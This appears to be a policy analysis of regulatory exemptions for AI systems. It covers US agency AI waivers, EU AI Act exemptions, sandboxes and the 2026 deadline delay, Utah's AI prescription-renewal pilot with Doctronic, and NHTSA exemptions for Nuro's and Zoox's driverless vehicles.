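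Some agencies said they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies. It had retired four others or moved them back to development. Those four no longer had to meet the requirements, but the department had also done what the memorandum asked by ceasing to use them.

Other agencies changed their classifications. The Energy Department had listed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, but relabelled both as not high-impact in its April inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is not usually a main basis for decisions about rights or safety. But the agencies had judged otherwise a few months earlier, and relabelling the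 systems exempted them from all seven requirements.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring procedures as still in development. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown at the time. It uses one of the government's most controversial systems, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces.

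The waiver FedScoop found was for an AI tool that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Energy Department, uses to search documents for lessons from past work. The memorandum requires a system's impact assessment to be reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. In the inventory field for this review, the department wrote that its chief AI officer "has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB". The department did not give a reason there or say which of the two grounds applied, and it did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

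The department may not have needed this waiver. It had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the seven practices did not apply. Los Alamos may also fall outside the memorandum because a contractor runs it, and the legal definition of an agency excludes government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, although the memorandum does cover AI used on an agency's behalf. The waiver is therefore weak evidence of how an agency would weigh a serious risk against its operations.

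The lack of waivers does not show that the requirements were easy to meet, because a waiver takes more work than the alternatives. It exempts a system only from the practices it names, and it requires a senior official's signature, a report to OMB, a public justification and a new certification every year. Reclassifying a system exempts it from every practice and requires a written note. An agency that misses the deadline breaks the rules but doesn't have to write anything. Officials who are short of time will probably choose one of these easier options, even when a waiver would be more honest. If NASA had waived its unfinished review, for example, the public could have examined its justification.

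Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. OMB could encourage agencies to use waivers by requiring the same signature and public explanation for a reclassification. The 2025 memorandum already directs agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, but OMB's reporting guidance gives instructions only for waivers.

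### Admitting a system before its assessment

The EU's AI Act applies to companies as well as governments. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete.

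The authority needs "exceptional reasons" that concern public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. For example, after a cyberattack on a power grid, the operator might ask to use an AI control system that was still being assessed. The authority could allow this within its own country for a limited period while the assessment continued. Protecting key industrial assets is the closest of these reasons to an economic benefit, but a company that only promised new jobs would struggle to qualify under it.

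The authority can grant permission only if it concludes that the system already complies with the Act's safety requirements. An urgent benefit can therefore give the provider more time to prove that a system is safe, but it can't lower the required level of safety. This makes Article 46 much closer to US aviation's equal-safety test than to the SANDBOX Act. Article 46 still adds some risk, because the authority must decide without the finished assessment and is more likely to miss a fault.

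Article 46 is also a limited shortcut, because a company that asks for an exemption would need an official to agree that its system complies. A competitor using the ordinary route might never need that agreement. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) notes that the Act relies on technical standards and conformity assessments and does not generally make public authorities approve high-risk systems. Many providers will be able to carry out their own assessments.

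The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If one of them does, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified and can have it withdrawn. Article 46 does not require the authority to tell the public.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can use the system first and ask for permission during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Discarding the results may be impossible in practice if the police have already arrested someone based on them. For products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, only the exemptions in those laws apply.

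Article 46 has applied since August 2, 2026, but nobody needs it yet because the duty to complete a conformity assessment has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities therefore haven't yet had to decide how strictly to read "exceptional reasons".

### Personal data and sandboxes

The EU AI Act's Article 59 comes closer to trading a protection for an unrelated benefit. EU privacy law generally stops an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Article 59 relaxes this rule for developers in a regulatory sandbox who are building AI to protect a substantial public interest. The qualifying areas include public health, public safety and the environment, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service.

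A developer might train a model to detect tumours using scans that a hospital took to treat its patients. The patients lose some control over their data, and the main benefit goes to people who fall ill later. The developer has to show that its project falls within one of the listed areas and that anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough, but it does not have to show how many lives the model would save.

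Other limits keep the possible harm small. The processing must not lead to any decision that affects the people whose data the developer uses. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this condition "particularly challenging". If the model spotted a tumour in a training scan, a strict reading would stop the hospital from acting on that result, even though the patient would want it to. The EU AI Act's *Recital 140* confirms that people keep all their other data-protection rights. Data-protection authorities also help supervise any sandbox project that uses personal data.

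The sandboxes come from Article 57. A company enters one to develop and test a system before sale, following a plan agreed with a regulator. Legal scholars and engineers have read the rules differently. Ahern concludes that a sandbox cannot relax legal requirements, and that completing one does not create a presumption that a system complies with the Act. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) write that regulators may grant temporary relief from duties such as keeping documents and logs if this does not endanger fundamental rights.

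Ahern's reading is probably better, because Buscemi and colleagues call their own understanding of the law provisional, and most of a provider's duties begin only when a system goes on sale. A company that has not finished its documents while in the sandbox may seem to have a waiver when its duty to finish them has not yet started.

A sandbox participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Upstart's no-action letter gave the company similar protection. Sandbox participants also receive a report at the end, which they can use as evidence in later audits.

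Ahern expects some companies to avoid the AI Act's sandboxes because they would reveal confidential information and get no legal relief in return. Most of the economic evidence for sandboxes comes from finance. Ahern cites studies there linking them to higher venture investment, but findings on whether they increase competition are mixed. Britain's original financial sandbox, which began in 2016, gave firms temporary relief from some rules, so its results may not apply to the AI Act's version.

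Governments have had little time to use either article. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by August 2027, extended from the original deadline of August 2026.

### Postponing the rules for everyone

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to move the deadline for many of its high-risk requirements. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those requirements would have started.

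| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

Since December 2, 2026, the law has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material.

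The official reason for the delay was cost. According to the law's recitals, technical standards, guidance and national regulators were all late, and keeping the original date would "risk a significant increase in implementation costs". The recitals that explain the delay do not estimate how much companies will save, or how many people the high-risk systems might harm in the extra 16 months. They claim that the changes will not reduce the level of protection. That may be true once the requirements apply, but a job applicant rejected by a badly tested hiring tool in early 2027 would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

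The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to produce the harmonised standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The organisations missed both dates. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the others. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it must work out for itself what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy require, and may have to redo the work later.

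Supporters of the omnibus also made a broader economic case. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) describes the talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" that surrounded it. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. A delay may well be a poor way to help European companies compete, because they save money for a year or so, their foreign rivals in the EU market get the same relief, and the eventual requirements stay largely the same.

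Unlike an exemption under Article 46, the delay did not require any company to apply or show that its system was safe. A company that was ready in July 2026 got the same extra time as one that had done nothing, so it lost some of the advantage of having prepared. But because the missing standards affected almost everyone, a general delay made more sense than individual exemptions. Regulators would otherwise have had to process large numbers of nearly identical requests, and many of them were not ready either.

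For some systems, the delay could become a permanent exemption, because systems already on sale when the requirements start do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. According to the omnibus, selling a single unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool on December 1, 2027 could still be selling identical copies in 2035 without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches a day later would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. Companies update most AI products often, so many will lose the exemption, but the clause still gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

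Another part of the omnibus does use an equal-safety test. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, requirements it can limit for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission can limit a requirement only if the product's own safety law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Companies would save the cost of proving the same thing twice.

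The omnibus also changed which systems count as high-risk. AI that a product uses only for convenience, efficiency or better performance is no longer a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The company defines the system's intended purpose, so it will often be the first to judge whether the high-risk rules apply, much as US agencies are when they classify their own AI.

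## Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals

Utah already grants waivers like those the SANDBOX Act would create at the federal level. Its AI Policy Act of 2024 set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for one company's AI product while the company tests it on the public. Utah calls these deals regulatory mitigation agreements. In January 2026, it announced one with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions.

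Companies in any industry can apply. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the programme is for AI products without a "good regulatory pathway", because Utah law is either unclear about them or forbids them. An agreement can set special terms for fines, compensation to users and the time a company gets to fix a violation, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions. To grant an agreement, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

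Boyd says agreements last one to three years. Doctronic's runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. The agreement requires the company to have enough expertise and money and a plan for monitoring risks, but sets no minimum benefit. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes state officials' task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief".

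### What the state relaxed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, although normally only a licensed professional may prescribe. Despite the title, all the parties had signed it by October 24, 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to penalise the company for unlicensed practice, or to discipline a Doctronic doctor whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber.

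The waiver also loosens some telehealth rules. For example, the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Privacy law still applies in full, and injured patients can still sue.

Utah cannot waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think that includes Doctronic's system. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

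The agreement lists 192 medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, melatonin and vitamin E, and excludes controlled substances. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. The AI then checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

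### When doctors stop reviewing each renewal

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month |

Under the signed text, doctors stop approving renewals in advance after 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter version, with 250 reviews in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that version could require 2,250 advance reviews. According to Perrone, doctors were still approving every order in July 2026, but the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals.

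The agreement has no pass mark for moving from one phase to the next. Doctronic must measure how often its doctors agree with the AI, but the text does not specify a minimum rate. However, the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a power the SANDBOX Act would not give federal officials.

Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of these a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients "of which Participant becomes aware", but it does not have to look for harm. If a patient on a blood thinner goes to hospital with internal bleeding, the hospital may never tell Doctronic, and the monthly report would then omit the case.

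The agreement does not require insurance either. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Such a policy helps patients only if the company is liable, and Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Slides for the state medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, later listed clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

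### The benefits and the evidence for them

The Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that such agreements would improve care, strengthen health providers' capacity and reduce costs. The claimed improvement in care is closely related to the rule that Utah relaxed, because licensing protects patients from bad prescribing and faster renewals might protect the same patients from missed doses.

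Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to "friction", such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the medicine. That would be 37,500 deaths nationally and about 375 in Utah, which has roughly 1 per cent of the population. A renewal service could prevent only some of these, since it does not make the medicine cheaper. The state also cites the 125,000 deaths in its memo, arguing that a safety analysis should count the harm that better access prevents. That reasoning is sound, but the figure covers the whole national problem, and Doctronic would solve only part of it.

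The agreement's list of performance measures also doesn't include whether patients take their medicine. The memo says adherence is being tracked. But about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no "robust evidence on benefits" because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

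The evidence on cost is mostly the price of a renewal, which is $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors. A patient who would otherwise book that visit saves $35, while one whose own doctor renews prescriptions for free pays $4 more. According to Medical Economics, the company says the fee covers identity checks and medical records, but Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, had promised that users would pay nothing for identity checks.

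All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and the memo cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults have no primary care provider. But the AI can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, so it cannot help people who have never been able to see one. To show a rural benefit, the state would need to know how many users live in the areas with shortages and how long they would otherwise have waited. The state's early feedback was anecdotal and included praise for the service's many languages and round-the-clock hours.

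Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of most long-term medicines, often for 30 days, without asking the prescriber, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met. The state cites both in its memo to argue that Doctronic's AI works with about as much information as existing services do. This comparison supports the state's case on safety, but the existing services also reduce the benefit that the AI adds, because many of Doctronic's users could have got their medicine another way.

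### How often doctors agreed with the AI

Most of the published evidence concerns how often the AI agrees with doctors. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. The figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations that the company submitted with its application. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of the consultations, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The company's scientists wrote the study, which had no independent review. The study also did not test renewals of long-term medicines, because its patients had new complaints.

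Fierce Healthcare reported more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew.

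The 97 per cent figure overstates the system's reliability. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second cleared about six of those. No second doctor reviewed the other 91, though one might have raised new doubts. All the reviewers were Doctronic doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a recent stomach ulcer, the doctor might have approved the renewal without knowing about it.

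From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures that the radio station KUER published and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites. That is about a quarter, far below the 72 per cent in the early report. The two percentages may measure different things, since some people probably gave up before the AI reached a recommendation.

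The company says there were no adverse events. But a doctor who agrees with a renewal is predicting that it will be safe, and the only way to check that prediction is to find out what happened to the patient.

### Objections and the state's replies

The American Medical Association objected as soon as the state announced the pilot. John Whyte, its chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They said that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the state medical board.

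The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Boyd's office replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not address the board's main worry about what would happen once doctors no longer saw each renewal.

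Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch and was "mostly" taking the company's word. A director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, said in the same article that the opposition came mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but Alan Smith, the board's chair, objected for a specific medical reason. The list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

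Another gap is that Doctronic does not alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves this to patients, though it does send its refill data to the national pharmacy database.

Outside security testers found that deliberate attempts to manipulate the system might succeed. The state replied on its status page that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. This response does not address atypical users, such as someone trying to get a medicine on the list that no doctor has prescribed for them.

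The May memo addressed several of the medical objections. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also considered letting the AI renew a prescription only if it had the patient's full health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth visit. It chose instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined.

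One of its reasons was that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease. The same memo includes kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful results that a full health record might hold.

The office also argued in its memo that the value of the pilot's data probably outweighed the remaining risks. The state had earlier told the board in a letter that the safeguards replicated the ordinary standard of care, which is close to an equal-safety test. The memo moves towards openly weighing risks against benefits, and those benefits go largely to future patients and policymakers, while current patients bear the risks.

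### More pilots and a draft law

Utah expanded the programme before it had strong results from the first pilot. It approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's AI must immediately pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added three more pilots in October 2026, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who advises the state on these pilots, had already warned of such "scope creep", although she considered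 most of Doctronic's medicines low risk.

The state has improved how it evaluates its AI pilots. It started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data and announced outside evaluators along with the October pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in late October, but the pilot was still running on December 1, so the state has presumably extended it.

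*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft bill on clinical AI that the office published on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count, so the later phases of Doctronic's pilot would not qualify. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controlled such a system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice as a doctor can be.

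### What a convincing trial would measure

Drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine early on condition that its maker runs a confirmatory trial, but Doctronic's agreement requires no trial with a comparison group. The state could run one by offering the AI service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, while the rest use the existing routes. Random selection matters because people who sign up on their own may be younger, healthier or more organised than those who do not, and the office admits in its memo that it does not know how far this skews its data.

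Pharmacy records would show what share of days each patient had medicine available over the following year. Patients may not take the medicine they collect, so the trial should also compare results such as blood pressure. Researchers would have to search both groups' hospital and emergency records for adverse drug events rather than wait for patients to complain.

A trial of the benefits would not need to be large. Suppose 70 per cent of patients normally keep up with their medicine and the AI service raises this to 75 per cent. A trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Doctronic received that many requests in about five months.

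Rare harms are much harder to rule out. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean record rules out only harm rates above about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible |
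|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even 3,000 renewals without serious harm would therefore not rule out a serious harm rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service handling a million renewals a year would seriously harm 1,000 people. Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September, so even a perfect record could not rule out a rate of 1 in 200. The calculation also assumes someone would notice every harm. If the company heard about only half of them, the limits in the table would double. Renewals that a doctor checked first measure the combined safety of the AI and the doctor, so they can't establish how safe the AI would be alone.

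In a large enough trial, some patients will be harmed whatever the AI does, because people on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when their doctors make no mistakes. Researchers would therefore have to compare rates of harm in the two groups. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 people in each group. At the pilot's pace, Doctronic would need more than seven years to recruit its half, even if every request came from a different patient. Utah could reach that number sooner by pooling data with other states. In the meantime, it could keep advance review for the medicines most likely to cause serious harm and let the AI renew only the safest ones without it.

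## Driverless vehicles exempted from US safety standards

US vehicle regulators were granting exemptions long before Utah's pilots, and they now grant them for driverless vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles and can exempt a manufacturer from some of them for a limited time. In 2020 it granted the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in commercial use, a delivery vehicle made by the start-up Nuro. In July 2026 it exempted a robotaxi made by Zoox, which Amazon owns.

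### Four grounds for an exemption

Section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA exempt vehicles from safety standards, and Part 555 of the agency's regulations sets out the procedures. NHTSA must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the purposes of vehicle safety law. The manufacturer must also qualify on at least one of the four grounds listed in section 30113.

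| Ground | Safety condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith | No specific level | Companies making up to 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
| The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle | Safety is not unreasonably lower | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
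| Complying would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is safe overall | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |

The low-emission ground for exemption is the only one based on a public benefit unrelated to safety. The U.S. Code defines a low-emission vehicle as one that meets federal clean-air standards and emits significantly less of at least one pollutant than those standards allow. This test is easy to pass, since any electric car qualifies, whether or not it replaces a more polluting one.

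Other benefits can count towards the public interest. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) included technological innovation, gains for consumers and environmental effects. As in aviation, though, these benefits can't make up for a less safe vehicle when the exemption is sought on the equal-safety ground.

### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro applied in October 2018 to have the R2X, later called the R2, exempted. This small electric vehicle carries groceries and other goods but no people, and its top speed is 25 miles an hour. Vehicles this slow must meet only one federal standard, which NHTSA wrote in 1998 because people were driving vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads.

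NHTSA waived three of that standard's requirements. The first requires mirrors, which help a human driver see behind the vehicle. The second requires a windshield of approved glass, which protects the people inside and lets the driver see out. The third limits how long a reversing camera's image can stay on after the vehicle stops reversing, because the image might distract the driver. NHTSA also adjusted the parts of its camera test that depend on a vehicle having a driver's seat, a steering wheel and a fuel tank.

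NHTSA compared the R2 with a hypothetical version that met the three requirements but was otherwise identical. It found the exempt version at least as safe, because there was nobody inside to protect or distract. Leaving off the mirrors might make it slightly safer, since they stick out and can hit pedestrians. Nuro said that removing the heavy windshield would allow a softer front end that would injure pedestrians less, but NHTSA did not count this benefit because Nuro had supplied no data.

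NHTSA concluded that the software's driving ability was irrelevant to the safety finding, because both versions being compared would use the same software. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected that a mirror is useful only if the driver reacts to what it shows, and wanted Nuro to prove that its software would react as well as a person. NHTSA replied that no federal standard covers automated driving, so Nuro was already free to use the software in a vehicle that had mirrors. Nuro had begun doing so in December 2018, when its R1 started delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona.

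NHTSA's legal reasoning seems sound, but it gives "at least as safe" a narrow meaning. The agency found only that the R2 was as safe as another driverless vehicle with the same software. Most people would probably want to know whether it is as safe as a van with a human driver.

NHTSA instead used the terms of the exemption to oversee the automated driving. Nuro had to report any crash within 24 hours and send more data within another week. Every 90 days it had to report its mileage, software changes, traffic violations, encounters with police and any occasion when a remote operator took over. It also had to be able to stop the whole fleet if the vehicles proved dangerous. Carmakers' lobbyists wanted any reporting to end with the two-year exemption, but NHTSA required it for as long as the vehicles were in use.

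### The environmental benefit nobody measured

Nuro applied for an exemption on the low-emission ground. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, questioned this because mirrors and windshields have nothing to do with an electric motor. NHTSA answered that the statute doesn't require such a connection. It added that letting any clean vehicle qualify gives companies another reason to build one.

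That incentive matters only if Nuro might otherwise have built a more polluting vehicle. Nuro would not have made a petrol-powered R2 if the agency had refused the exemption, and the agency itself compared the R2 with an electric vehicle that had mirrors. The exemption therefore added almost no environmental benefit, apart from any energy saved by making the vehicle lighter.

Supporters also argued that delivery vehicles could replace car trips to the shops and combine several errands into one journey. NHTSA accepted this as a possible benefit but wrote that it could not "fully predict" how large it would be. The exemption's terms required Nuro to count its miles, but not its electricity use or the car trips its deliveries replaced. Without those figures, NHTSA could not tell whether a delivery had replaced a drive or a walk.

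The decision would have been the same without any environmental benefit. NHTSA found no loss of safety, so it never had to decide how much loss would be unreasonable. It also approved the R2 on the equal-safety ground. In a footnote, the agency wrote that established technologies such as battery-electric cars could not justify "much, if any, lessening of safety". This limit is sensible, but it isn't in the statute, so a future administrator could allow a greater loss of safety.

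The exemption allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 vehicles by February 2022, but the company built only a small fleet. The R2's jobs included delivering pizzas for Domino's in Houston in 2021. Nuro later delayed production of a successor and in 2024 turned to licensing its driving software to other companies.

### A petition without an answer

General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary Cruise petitioned NHTSA in 2022 to let them use the Origin, an electric shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, as a robotaxi. NHTSA asked for public comments that summer but never decided. In October 2023, one of Cruise's existing robotaxis in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. GM shelved the Origin in 2024 and withdrew the petition.

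Other petitions stalled as the Origin's did. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that NHTSA had spent years reviewing several without acting on them. A company can't easily plan a factory without knowing whether it may sell the product, and it could at least learn what to change from a refusal with reasons. But in Cruise's case the delay may also have prevented harm. If NHTSA had approved the Origin in early 2023, Cruise could have put many more vehicles on the road before the San Francisco crash exposed its problems.

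### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox's robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. The company originally maintained that the vehicle met all federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigated that claim. In August 2025 the agency exempted the vehicles under a separate power, which the U.S. Code limits to purposes such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA had opened this exemption programme to American-built vehicles four months earlier.

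The first exemption let Zoox carry passengers but not charge them. Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met the standards. NHTSA then closed its investigation, noting that all of Zoox's purpose-built vehicles still on public roads now had an exemption. The arrangement gave the agency conditions it could enforce, but it also excused Zoox from meeting the standards when its claim to meet them was in doubt.

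On August 22, 2025, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight safety standards, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The standards cover wipers, defrosting, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glass and two kinds of occupant protection. The request was bigger than Nuro's, especially since Zoox's vehicles carry people at up to 75 miles an hour.

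Zoox could have tried the low-emission ground because its vehicle is electric, but it relied on equal overall safety. That stricter ground was probably the better choice for a passenger vehicle, because using the low-emission ground would have raised questions about how much safety Zoox was giving up.

NHTSA granted the exemption eleven months later, for two years starting July 31, 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year and charge for rides where state and local authorities allow it. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the vehicle's systems exceed the "equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving worked properly, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026).

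NHTSA will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. These terms are more flexible than Nuro's, which is useful when software can change every few weeks. But people who commented on the application could not know all the conditions, because NHTSA will set some of them later.

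The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the petition partly because automated vehicles could give disabled and older people, many of whom can't drive, better access to jobs and medical care. However, in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, the Chamber attributed this benefit to automated vehicles in general. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, already gives driverless rides in modified ordinary cars. Only rides that Waymo and others would not have provided should count as a benefit of the exemption.

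### From exemptions to new standards

NHTSA announced further changes along with the Zoox decision in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It is updating its guidance for applicants, and a new rule lets the administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the company received it. Zoox could benefit immediately because it had 105 vehicles on the road that month. NHTSA was also reviewing an application from Robomart for another low-speed vehicle.

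The agency also wants to rewrite the standards that assume a human driver, including those for brake pedals and mirrors. It expects that once it has done so, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". Processing a separate petition for every robotaxi without mirrors makes little sense when the agency always gives the same answer.

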